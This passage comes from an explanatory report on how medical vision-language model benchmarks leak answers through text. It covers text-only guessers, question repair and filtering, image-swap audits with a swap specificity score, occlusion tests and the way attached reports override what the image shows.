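### How much accuracy survives

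Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The medical benchmarks were at the upper end of that range.

This ratio is not corrected for chance, which matters most for VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep two thirds of its accuracy, even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Correcting for chance also changes the results on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 exam questions with five options each. The table uses Asadi and colleagues' counts for three of the models.

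| MedXpertQA-MM | With image | Without image | Plain ratio | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Without the image, all three models still score well above the 20% they would get by guessing, so the benchmark does leak. But how much it leaks depends heavily on the model, and the model with the best full score relied least on the text. A team therefore can't apply one leakage figure to every assistant.

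### Questions that doctors consider unanswerable without the image

A set of stress tests that circulated as a preprint in 2025 checked whether these scores fall to chance, as one might expect, when doctors first pick out the questions that need the image. Topol (2026), one of the researchers, announced the tests' publication in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, calling the models "not ready".

The team began with case quizzes from two medical journals. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA* and from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They then selected 175 NEJM questions that require the image to answer correctly. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it mostly refused to answer.

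Changing the answer options gives some idea of where GPT-5's extra 18 points came from.

| GPT-5 on the 175 questions | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Same options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

GPT-5's text-only score dropped to chance after the wrong options were replaced, which suggests that it had been using the original ones to work out the right answer. If it had memorised the answers, it should still have recognised the right one among the new options. With the image, it scored higher than before, so the new options were probably easier to rule out by looking.

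### Training a text-only guesser

Running an existing model without images shows only what that model can already do. A test may contain patterns that the model has not learned but a developer's next model will learn from similar questions. To find these patterns, a team can train a small language model on the text of the questions and measure how well it does on questions left out of its training.

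Asadi and colleagues tested whether a model could pass ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, without seeing the images. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On the benchmark's private test set, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had never received, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

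The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence of medical skill, since the guesser had trained on 100,000 questions built in the same way. It does show that a developer could reach the top of this leaderboard with a model that would be useless in a hospital. Keeping the test set private did not prevent this, because the private questions shared the patterns of the public ones. Anyone who uses such questions as a training reward runs the same risk.

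Wang and colleagues trained two guessers, one on answer options alone and one on questions with options, and tested them on 3,743 other questions.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options-only guesser | Question-and-options guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS | 17.2% | 33.0% | 87.8% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 25.0% | 51.7% | 70.2% |
| NEJM Image Challenge | 20.0% | 34.5% | 56.1% |
| MedThinkVQA | 20.0% | 57.8% | 54.7% |
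| MMMU Health and Medicine | 26.0% | 33.9% | 47.7% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.0% | 26.5% | 34.4% |

A model that saw only the answer options scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, a test meant to require reasoning across several images. The second guesser, which also saw the questions, did slightly worse, but it was a different model with different training data, so this doesn't mean that the questions were a hindrance. The options alone were much less helpful on MedXpertQA-MM.

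Many benchmarks come without a training set. For these, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose dividing the test questions into five parts. A text-only model trains on four parts and answers the fifth, and the procedure repeats until every question has been answered by a model that never trained on it. The team also scores the same model before this training. That score reflects what the model already knew, and the difference between the two scores is what it learned from patterns in the test.

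Brown and colleagues applied this to general benchmarks and found two problems that need different fixes. On VSI-Bench, which has questions about rooms filmed on video, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the answers to its counting questions were "2", which a designer can fix by balancing the answers. On MMMU, a test of university subjects, training made almost no difference (34.2 before and 33.6 after), yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the questions correctly without the images. Models can answer these questions from knowledge they acquired earlier, so the only fix is to write questions that need the image.

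The procedure took 36 minutes for 5,130 questions on one high-end graphics processor. A hospital with its own test set could run it on every new version.

### Repairing questions

Once the team knows which questions leak, it can rewrite or remove them. Rewriting also tests whether models use the suspected cue. Wang and colleagues took questions with a particular flaw and used GPT-5.4 to make the smallest edit that would remove it. For example, where the correct option was the longest, they lengthened one or two wrong options and left the image, the question and the correct option unchanged. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on both versions.

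| Flaw removed | Questions | Average change in accuracy | Change for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points | −1.8 |
| Wrong options stand out through words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points | −1.4 |
| Correct option is the only one with a certain kind of phrase, such as a location | 101 | −4.77 points | −0.5 |

Models might lose accuracy on a rewritten question because it is harder, so the researchers checked which options the models chose instead. After the length edits, models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the questions had only become more confusing, both should have been chosen more often. In a second experiment, the researchers shortened the correct option and gave the models only the options. Models then chose the correct option 6.79 points less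 often. In 21 cases where the "edited" text was identical to the original, the rate barely changed. The added wording may still make a wrong option more believable, but length itself clearly has some influence.

A drop of 6.58 points on the 306 questions would lower the overall benchmark score by only about a quarter of a point, because they make up 4% of the 7,706. The strongest model lost little, and its result for length is compatible with no effect, but MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version lost 9.3 points on the same questions. Such flaws could therefore distort a comparison between a small specialist model and a large general one, even where they hardly change the average.

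Rewriting a question can make it medically invalid. Experts reviewed 150 of the edits and judged eight invalid, so a team that repairs questions this way needs a clinician to read each one.

### Dropping questions

Removing leaky questions is quicker. Asadi and colleagues call their method B-Clean, and it works as follows:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark with the images silently removed.
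2. Drop each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only guesser on the benchmark's training set and the dropped questions, and drop whatever else it gets right.
4. Run all the models, with images, on what remains.

They applied it, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of each of the three benchmarks, leaving 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM. On those 514 questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.8% to 52.3%. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

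B-Clean also removes questions that a model got right by luck, so the 41.1% does not measure GPT-5.1's true ability with images. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of them (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would discard about half of a test that leaked nothing. It actually removed 74% of the questions, which is too many for luck alone to explain.

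Lucky guesses without the images also lower a model's score on the questions that remain after cleaning. A hypothetical model reads the image correctly on 500 of 1,000 five-option questions and guesses on the rest, getting 100 of those right and scoring 60% overall. Without images, it guesses on all 1,000 and gets 200 right. If its guess on each question is the same with and without the image, removing those 200 leaves 400 questions whose images it reads correctly and 400 that it always gets wrong. Its score falls to 50%, even though the text gave nothing away. Something like this probably happened on MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, where GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images after cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

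The 1,000-question subset that Wang and colleagues built through filtering and repairs has similar oddities. Text-only accuracy was 5.21%, far below chance, so the wording of the remaining questions tends to point models to a wrong answer. Models did slightly better with only the image and options (28.47%) than when they also had the question (26.59%). The researchers classified 70 errors on this subset, and the largest group (29) came from faults in the question or its data. Selecting questions that models get wrong seems to have kept many of the faulty ones.

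Comparing the filter with random removal of questions can at least show whether it does anything useful. Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easy to predict from statistical patterns. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without vision grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. On MMMU, where there was little to learn from the text, filtering did no better than random removal. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty, though, because the filter removed 86% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

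So a cleaned benchmark is good for ranking the models that went through the cleaning together. If another vendor's model is added, the team has to repeat the whole procedure. To reduce the effect of luck, the team could ask each question without its image several times, shuffling the options each time, and drop only the questions that models answer correctly more often than chance.

### When the text is real evidence

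Doctors read the history before they look at the image, and a good history may leave only one or two likely diagnoses. Answering such a question correctly without the image is therefore not a fault in a model. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the *Nature Medicine* study considered most of the *JAMA* questions answerable from the text, which fits GPT-5's loss of less than four points when the images were removed.

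This is a good defence of the model, but it doesn't show that the test measures how well the model reads images. A benchmark on which the image adds four points is of little use to a hospital that wants an assistant to find things in X-rays. The useful figure is the difference between the scores with full input and with text only, which is much larger on some tests. *MedRealMM* (2026), built from online consultations in China, found that patients' own pictures added 14 to 20 points to the scores of frontier models, which scored between 23.2 and 35.1 with text only. The defence also doesn't apply to the options-only results, because there the model has no history to reason from.

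### Results on newer models

The models in *Mirage* and the *Nature Medicine* tests date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may rely more on the image. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, close to the 58.2% that the smaller MedGemma 1.5 scored with images. But Gemma 4 scored 68.8%.

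PSF-Med (2026), a leaderboard for chest X-ray questions, published results for newer frontier models in August. It used the 500 hardest yes-or-no questions from each of several collections, so the scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary sample.

| Accuracy with images | MIMIC | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | 58.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.8% | 72.0% |
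| Kimi K3 | 66.9% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.6% | 87.6% |

On MIMIC, Opus 5 beat a program that always answers "yes" by only five points. In a third collection, VinDr, the correct answer to all 500 questions was "yes", so the same program would score 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.8%. Counting how often each answer is correct takes a minute and should come before any of the other checks.

The leaderboard also includes results for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, with the images removed. On MIMIC, 59% of its answers matched those it gave with the images, compared with 52% expected by chance. When it received the same images a second time, 93% of its answers stayed the same. So GPT-5-mini depended on the images for these questions, even though it was right only 68% of the time.

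The company Mercor tested recent models on 200 held-out questions that extend MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 79.5% on the public questions to 64.7% on the new ones, Opus 5 from 79.8% to 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5% to 62.7%. The models may have seen the public questions in training, or the new questions may be harder. With only 200 questions, each new score has a margin of error of almost seven points, so the order of the three models is uncertain. Mercor tested the models with the images in both sets and has no text-only scores from this comparison, so a team considering one of these models would have to run the text-only test itself.

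## Testing whether an assistant's answer depends on the image

The usual test of whether an assistant uses the images it receives is an image swap, which replaces the patient's image with another patient's and leaves the question unchanged. The share of answers that change is the assistant's image sensitivity.

How much the answer should change after an image swap depends on the new image. The answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" should stay the same if both X-rays show a pneumothorax, and change if only one of them does. A team needs both kinds of swap, because an assistant that answered at random would also change many of its answers.

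### Two swaps and a score

An audit based on this idea tested eight systems with public weights. It came from the group that reported the 55.3% result for a text-only MedGemma. Most of the audit's questions asked, yes or no, whether a chest X-ray showed a named finding. The correct answers were report-derived labels, meaning that software had read each radiologist's report and marked findings as present or absent.

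The audit works as follows:

1. Ask the question with the patient's own X-ray, and keep the cases that the system answers correctly.
2. Make a same-label swap. The new X-ray comes from another patient with the same label for this finding, so the answer should not change. The percentage of answers that stay the same is the unrelated-image answer rate (UAR).
3. Make an opposite-label swap. The new patient has the opposite label, so the answer should change. The percentage that do is the opposite-label flip rate (OFR).
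4. If a radiologist has drawn a box around the finding, cover the box with a black rectangle. Then uncover it and cover an equal area elsewhere.
5. Replace the X-ray with random noise, then with a photograph of a cat, and then send no image at all.

The second and third steps give the main score, the swap specificity premium:

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR}).$$

The part in brackets is the percentage of answers that changed when they should have stayed the same. Subtracting it removes the changes that any new image would have caused.

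One of the eight systems was a simple classifier that received the X-ray but no text. It changed 59.5% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap and kept 82.3% after a same-label swap. Its SSP was therefore 59.5 − (100 − 82.3) = 41.8.

A model that always answers "yes" keeps every answer under both swaps, so its UAR is 100, its OFR is 0, and its score is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. It scores 0 even on a test where every patient has the finding and it is 100% accurate. A model that tosses a coin also scores 0, because half of its answers change under either swap.

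SSP can also be read as a measure of accuracy on the replacement X-rays. Each question gets one replacement with the finding and one without it, so SSP equals the percentage of correct answers on X-rays with the finding plus the percentage on X-rays without it, minus 100. The classifier's SSP of 41.8 means it was right on about 71% of the replacement X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How the eight systems did

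The auditors sorted the systems by a rule they had fixed before running the opposite-label swaps. A system "uses the image" if its SSP is above zero by more than chance could explain. It "ignores the image" if no answer changes under either swap. Any other system is "unstable", because its answers change without following the label.

| System | Input | Correct answers changed by an opposite-label swap | Category |
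|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | X-ray | 60% | Uses the image |
| Gemma 4, 26B | X-ray and question | 54% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4B | X-ray and question | 53% | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | X-ray and question | 48% | Uses the image |
| Mistral Small 4, 119B | X-ray and question | 15% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med, 7B | X-ray and question | 0% | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma, 27B, without images | Question | 0% | Ignores the image |
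| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | Question | 0% | Ignores the image |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, received every X-ray and answered "yes" for all of them. Mistral's answers changed, but too rarely in the right direction. On a second set of questions, from CheXpert, Mistral changed 8.7% of its correct answers when the label changed and about 8% when it didn't. Each of the eight systems stayed in the same category on that set as on the first.

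When the new X-ray had the opposite label, even the four systems that use the image kept, on average, about half of their correct answers, which were now wrong. The rate varied widely by finding. These systems changed 67% to 92% of their answers about pneumonia and consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed fewer than 6%. A model can therefore pass the audit overall and still be almost no help with atelectasis.

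The text-only MedGemma beat two of the five vision-language models on the pooled questions. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on the part of the test where every finding was present. On CheXpert, where the correct answer was "no" slightly more often, it scored 47.1%, below the 52.9% for always answering "no". On the questions that need the image, Gemma 4 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on "yes" questions and on "no" questions) of 63.4%, and the text-only model reached 53.0%.

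Two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half of them about findings that were present, and scored 86% and 82%. The eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that use the image reported disease in 40% to 49% of the X-rays labelled as free of it, far more often than the radiologists did. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224, which may be too coarse to show the edge of a slightly collapsed lung.

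Such a comparison can easily go wrong. All 80 X-rays in a second set had the finding in question, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%, the text-only MedGemma 83.8% and the majority vote of three radiologists 76.3%.

The radiologists' scores also help to interpret SSP. An accuracy of 86% on a balanced set corresponds to an SSP of about 72, and 82% corresponds to 64. Label errors probably explain some of the gap below 100, because the software may have misread a report or the original radiologist may have seen other views of the patient. So an SSP of 100 is unrealistic, and an assistant that scores 65 might be about as good as a radiologist.

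### Depending on the wrong part of the image

A high SSP shows that the answers depend on something in the image that differs with the label, which can be a shortcut. The invented assistant from hospital A reports a pneumothorax whenever the X-ray shows a chest drain. At that hospital, 80% of X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain, and 97.8% of X-rays without a pneumothorax show no drain. If the replacement X-rays also come from hospital A, the assistant's SSP is 80 + 97.8 − 100 = 77.8, almost twice the real classifier's score.

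If the replacements come from invented hospital B, where only 10% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 5% of the others show a drain, the same assistant gets 10 + 95 − 100 = 5. A team can therefore learn more by taking replacements from a place where the suspected cue is less tied to the disease. It can also use matched pairs, two studies whose labels agree on every finding except the one in question. The auditors matched only on that one finding, so the two X-rays could also differ in drains, other diseases, scanner and view.

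Two images with the same label can also differ in severity, so a swap may replace a large pneumothorax with a tiny one. Even a careful assistant might miss the tiny one, and the audit would count the changed answer against it.

The black rectangles test whether the answer depends on the area where the disease is visible. The auditors had boxes for 452 cases, all with the finding present. Where it fit, they placed the comparison rectangle at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The radiologists did the same task on 100 of these cases.

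| Correct answers that changed | Marked region covered | Equal region elsewhere covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| First radiologist | 38.4% | 9.3% |
| Second radiologist | 13.3% | not tested |

The classifier changed the most answers in the opposite-label swaps and the fewest when the marked region was hidden. It may have relied on signs of disease outside the rectangle or on something like a drain, and this test can't show which. The radiologists also kept most of their answers when the region was hidden, and the rates at which they changed answers differ by a factor of almost three, so there is no obvious rate that a good assistant should reach.

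Part of the problem is that many of the boxes were inaccurate. Two radiologists checked 120 of them. One judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. The boxes around enlarged hearts were all accurate, but each radiologist accepted at most one box in 15 for fluid spread through the lungs. Some findings also had several boxes, and the auditors hid only one at a time. Occlusion therefore suits a finding with clear borders much better than a diffuse one.

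The auditors also found that the models were less confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed with the rectangle in place and 93.5% for those that didn't. This may be harmless, because obvious disease often extends beyond the marked region, which makes the model more confident and its answer harder to change. But the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was also between 80.7% and 98.0%, so a hospital can't use a confidence cut-off in place of these tests.

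Noise and photographs were the least informative replacements. When given either one, the three vision-language models that use the image answered "no" to every question about a finding. Their accuracy was therefore the share of questions whose correct answer was "no", about 40% here. Always answering "no" would score 53% on CheXpert. The result doesn't show whether a model found no pneumonia in a picture of a cat or recognised that the picture wasn't an X-ray. Such pictures are still a useful addition to the missing-image check for failed uploads.

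### When the assistant also reads a report

The assistants in the swap audit received only an image and a short question. In a hospital, the software may add the patient's history or an earlier report, and the assistant can find the answer in that text. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley and Manrai, 2023) reports this behavior in GPT-4 and other early models on 1,014 medical cases. The models became more accurate as the text became more informative, while people reading the same images did not improve. Even a mild hint at a wrong diagnosis made the models fail on images they had read correctly without text.

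In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how much a report reduces a model's sensitivity to the image. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 3,199 chest X-rays, each with a report, and asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each X-ray. They then swapped the X-ray, kept the question and report the same, and asked again. They also repeated the whole test without the report. Swapping the X-ray changed 4.26% of the answers when the report was included and 20.94% when it was left out.

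These figures should be compared with about 21% rather than 100%, because that is the share of answers a perfect reader who ignored the report would have changed. In 99.4% of cases the new X-ray was of the same patient, typically taken some months earlier or later, and the label changed for only 21% of the questions. Without the report, MedGemma changed close to that share of its answers, but often the wrong ones, since its balanced accuracy from the image alone was only 66.5%.

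With the report included, the few remaining answer changes were no more common when the disease label had changed than when it hadn't. Under the researchers' original prompt, MedGemma changed 4.3% of its answers when the label had changed and 4.8% when it hadn't. This behaviour would probably count as unstable under the swap audit.

Including a report might make the answer depend less on the image simply because it makes the prompt longer. To check this, the researchers asked one question about each X-ray and varied the text.

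| Text given with the X-ray | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Neutral prose as long as the report | 8.2% |
| The full report | 1.4% |
| The report without the sentences on the finding | 11.6% |
| One sentence stating the reference answer | 3.1% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from text that contains the answer. When the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences to state the opposite, MedGemma gave the original answer only 4.3% of the time. In 400 cases, they also blocked the model's attention to the report. Doing this in every layer raised the share of changed answers from 1.5% to 7.75%, compared with 12% when there was no report. Blocking it only from layer 32 of 62 onwards had no effect, perhaps because earlier layers had already copied the relevant information from the report.

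In one version of the prompt, the model was warned that the report might be wrong or might not describe this image, and was told to answer from the image. This did not help. The share of changed answers was 1.5%, compared with 1.2% without the warning and 18.3% when the report was absent.

The report did not reduce image sensitivity for every finding. For atelectasis and medical devices, MedGemma changed fewer answers without the report than with it, because without the report it answered "yes" almost every time. Overall, the report also reduced image sensitivity in models from two other families. In Qwen3.5, removing the report raised the share of changed answers by 13.3 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter version and 19.6 in the 27-billion-parameter version, so the effect was not smaller in the larger model.

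Following the report is sensible if it describes the image on the screen, because a radiologist wrote it and MedGemma reads X-rays much less well than a radiologist. The study can't show how often the reports were mistaken, because its labels come from the same reports. Following the report is dangerous when an old report is attached to a new X-ray. In 1,038 pairs where the X-ray was newer than the report and the finding's label had changed in between, MedGemma's answer agreed with the old report 90% of the time.

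### Changing the text instead of the image

A team can also keep the X-ray and swap the text. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, using 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal. Eight models had to say whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal.

| Accuracy against the original label | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL |
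|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray and its own text | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Same X-ray, text from a patient with the opposite label | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Same text, X-ray from a patient with the opposite label | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% | 50% |

The high score in the third row is a bad result. After the swap, the original label describes only the text, so a score of 82% means that GPT-5 usually gave the answer the text supported, whatever the new X-ray showed. The second row also shows that GPT-5 relied on the text. If it had ignored the false text, it would have scored about 67%, as it did with the X-ray alone.

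A fall from 83% to 18% means that at least 78% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong. Restrepo and colleagues give a rate of 62%, but this doesn't fit their formula, so the accuracies are safer to use. They describe the text in one place as the patient's history and in another as a report with the radiologist's findings, so it is also unclear how much of the answer the text gave away. Relying on a history over an X-ray is a worse fault than relying on a radiologist's reading of it. The text-only score of 83% suggests that the text often came close to stating the answer.

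The problem persists in the generation of models that replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.5 chose the right label for 30.4% of X-rays from the image alone. Adding an accurate preliminary note raised this to 70.8%, and adding a false one lowered it to 10.8%.

Restrepo and colleagues prompted the models to put the image first, but this made no meaningful difference. The warning to MedGemma also failed, although a similar warning did help GPT-5.5 in the small trial by Lee and colleagues. A vendor who relies on such an instruction should have to show that it works in their product.

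Text that has little to do with the question can also change answers. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports of earlier scans, such as a brain scan or a knee X-ray. The reports were normal when the current chest X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal when it was normal. With all five reports, MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%, while GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84%. One of the five was a relevant report, of an earlier chest X-ray, that contradicted the current image, so the effect of unrelated reports alone may be smaller.

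### Occlusion in drafted reports

All of these tests use questions with a fixed set of answers, but a drafted report may contain a dozen statements, and the assistant chooses which findings to mention. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) adapted occlusion to such reports. They used two collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark where each disease is visible, had eight models write reports before and after selected regions were covered, and compared the results.

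Their method separates two faults. In a direct shortcut, the report still mentions a disease after the researchers have covered its visible evidence. For example, it describes fluid around the left lung when a black rectangle hides that area. In a contextual shortcut, covering one disease makes the model stop reporting another that remains fully visible. For example, a report might omit the fluid once the researchers hide the enlarged heart next to it.

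The second fault may arise because one written finding prompts the next, as Srivastava and colleagues suspect. Hiding the heart should remove "enlarged heart" from the report, so the test can detect this. It can't show whether the influence passes through the words or comes directly from the pixels. Some influence is legitimate, since radiologists treat an enlarged heart as a reason to suspect fluid in the lungs.

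Shortcut behaviour varied widely between the eight models and between the two collections. The models that scored best on the usual report measures did not always rely most on the right regions, so a high report score cannot replace the test. The weaknesses of the boxes also affect this test. If a box misses part of the disease, a model that correctly reports the part still visible will appear to use a direct shortcut.

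### Choosing a test

A test should generally give the assistant exactly what it will receive at the hospital, in the same prompt, and change only the input whose influence is in doubt.

| How the hospital will use the assistant | Test to run | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image and a short question | Same-label and opposite-label swaps | A label for each finding |
| Image, question and a history or report | Both swaps, with the text and without it, then a text swap | Labels, and the text as the hospital's software would attach it |
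| Drafting reports | Both swaps, checking each finding in the draft, then occlusion | Labels, and boxes for findings with clear borders |
| Any use where an upload can fail | A missing image and an unrelated picture | Nothing further |

The swaps come first because they need only a few thousand extra answers. They require no access to the model's internals, so a team can also run them on a closed commercial assistant or on an AI judge that sees the image. The team should match the replacement X-rays to the originals on view and, where it can, on the cues in its inventory. A radiologist should re-read a sample of the replacements, since a wrong label makes a correct answer look wrong.

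Each finding needs enough cases of its own. With 200 correct answers, an OFR near 50 and a UAR near 80, the margin of error on the SSP is about nine points either way. With 50 correct answers, it is about 18 points, which is too wide to distinguish an assistant that reads the image poorly from one that ignores it.

If the SSP for a finding is close to zero with the hospital's usual text attached, the team should check the SSP without the text. If that is also close to zero, the assistant can't read this finding, and the hospital should not use the assistant for that purpose. If it is much higher, the assistant can read the finding but follows the text when it is attached. The hospital can then withhold the text, or keep it and treat the answer as a summary of the report, not as a second reading of the X-ray.

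## Finding which cue drives an answer

An assistant can pass an image-swap test by looking at the chest drain and ignoring the lung, so a team that knows the answer depends on the image still has to find out which part of the image matters. The methods for this differ in the access they need and in how much they prove.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing one cue | Edited images | The cue changes the answer |
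| Comparing accuracy with and without the cue | Real patients with labels for both cue and disease | The model does worse in one group, for whatever reason |
| Searching for failing groups | A numerical summary of each image | Some group does badly, and a person must work out what its members share |
| Shortcut testing | Retraining the model many times | Under this training, performance depends on how strongly the model encodes an attribute |
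| Detector models | Normal images and a way to alter them | The cue accompanies the label in a dataset |
| Saliency maps, attention heads, internal features | The model's weights | Something inside the model responds to the cue |

The first three work on a commercial assistant whose weights are secret. Most of the evidence for the others comes from image classifiers.

### Changing the cue and keeping the disease

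A team can start by sorting real patients by whether they have the disease and whether the cue is visible. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant retrains it, and it now uses both the lung and the drain. The team collects 100 X-rays for each of the four combinations of disease and cue, and counts how often the assistant reports a pneumothorax.

| Invented figures: reported as pneumothorax | Drain visible | No drain |
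|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 95% | 45% |
| No pneumothorax | 60% | 5% |

The drain's effect, the difference between the two columns, is 50 points in patients with a pneumothorax and 55 in those without one. The disease's effect, the difference between the two rows, is 35 points with a drain and 40 without. The drain therefore affects the answer more than the disease does.

An ordinary test at hospital A would hide this, because 80% of the X-rays there that show a pneumothorax also show a drain, compared with only 2% of the others. The assistant would report a pneumothorax in 85% of the patients who have one and 6% of those who don't. The 79-point difference would look like the effect of the disease.

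The four groups contain different patients, though, and doctors may put drains into the larger pneumothoraces. To hold the patient fixed, the team erases the drain from the 100 X-rays that show both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the rate falls from 95% to 70%. As a control, it also erases a strip of the same size and shape elsewhere in the same X-rays, leaving the drain in place. The rate then falls to 90%, so editing alone lowers it by five points. If the erasure removed the whole drain and nothing else relevant, the drain accounts for 20 points (90 − 70) of the original 50-point difference, and the other 30 come from differences between the patients.

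The control edit comes from Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, who used it to test whether models notice that a disease has gone. Gurram erased polyps, tumours and other findings with software that fills the gap with plausible tissue, then repeated the edit elsewhere in the image. The score is the difference between two rates:

$$P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{finding erased}) - P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{control edit}).$$

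"Refer" means the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that reacts equally to any edit scores zero. Models trained on edited images can develop this problem by learning that an edit means "absent". One model trained without control edits wrongly denied 43% of findings after an edit with an unfamiliar tool. Training with control edits cut this to between 16% and 23%.

Gurram also shows why a doctor has to check the edited images. Nine frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reported between 41% and 62% of the erased findings. But two trainee physicians, who did not know which images were edited, also saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Some of the models' apparent errors may be correct reports of disease that the software left behind. The evidence that models report absent findings is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings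 suggested that the erasures had worked and the frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

Side markers and burned-in text are the easiest cues to edit because they usually lie outside the body. Erasing a drain requires filling in the lung behind it, and may also remove the edge of the collapsed lung. Changing the patient's position requires redrawing the whole image. For these harder edits, researchers use generative models to produce counterfactual images, which show how the same patient's X-ray would have looked with one thing changed. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) proposes using such images to flip the suspected cue throughout a test set. If the predictions change a lot while the disease labels stay the same, the classifier was using the cue.

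In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a cue whose strength they controlled. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each with a stronger link between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray beam. Changing only the beam direction flipped 11% of predictions when there was no artificial link and 47% when the link was strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

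The rise from 11% to 47% is more informative than either number alone, because the edits were imperfect. In the researchers' general checks, a separate classifier found the original fluid status in only 73% of images after the view was changed. On another dataset, edits to devices succeeded 73% of the time, also according to a classifier. Using these edits to test for a drain cue might therefore leave many drains partly visible.

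A model can also use one disease as a cue for another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and tested four existing models on them. All four also raised their predictions for findings that the researchers had not added. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Some of these increases may be correct. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. But for most findings other than an enlarged heart, they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of that finding's images. A model that reports an enlarged heart after the software adds a mass may be describing what the software drew.

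A classifier can also use signs of disease as a cue for a medical device. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier kept reporting devices after an edit had removed them, probably because devices often accompanied fluid around the lungs in its training data. A faint trace of the device would produce the same result, so a doctor also needs to check the edited images for traces.

For an assistant that writes answers, the team should record the direction in which each answer changes. A cue that shifts answers towards one diagnosis needs a different remedy from one that only makes them unstable, such as the arrows that Lee and colleagues drew.

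### Comparing groups of real patients

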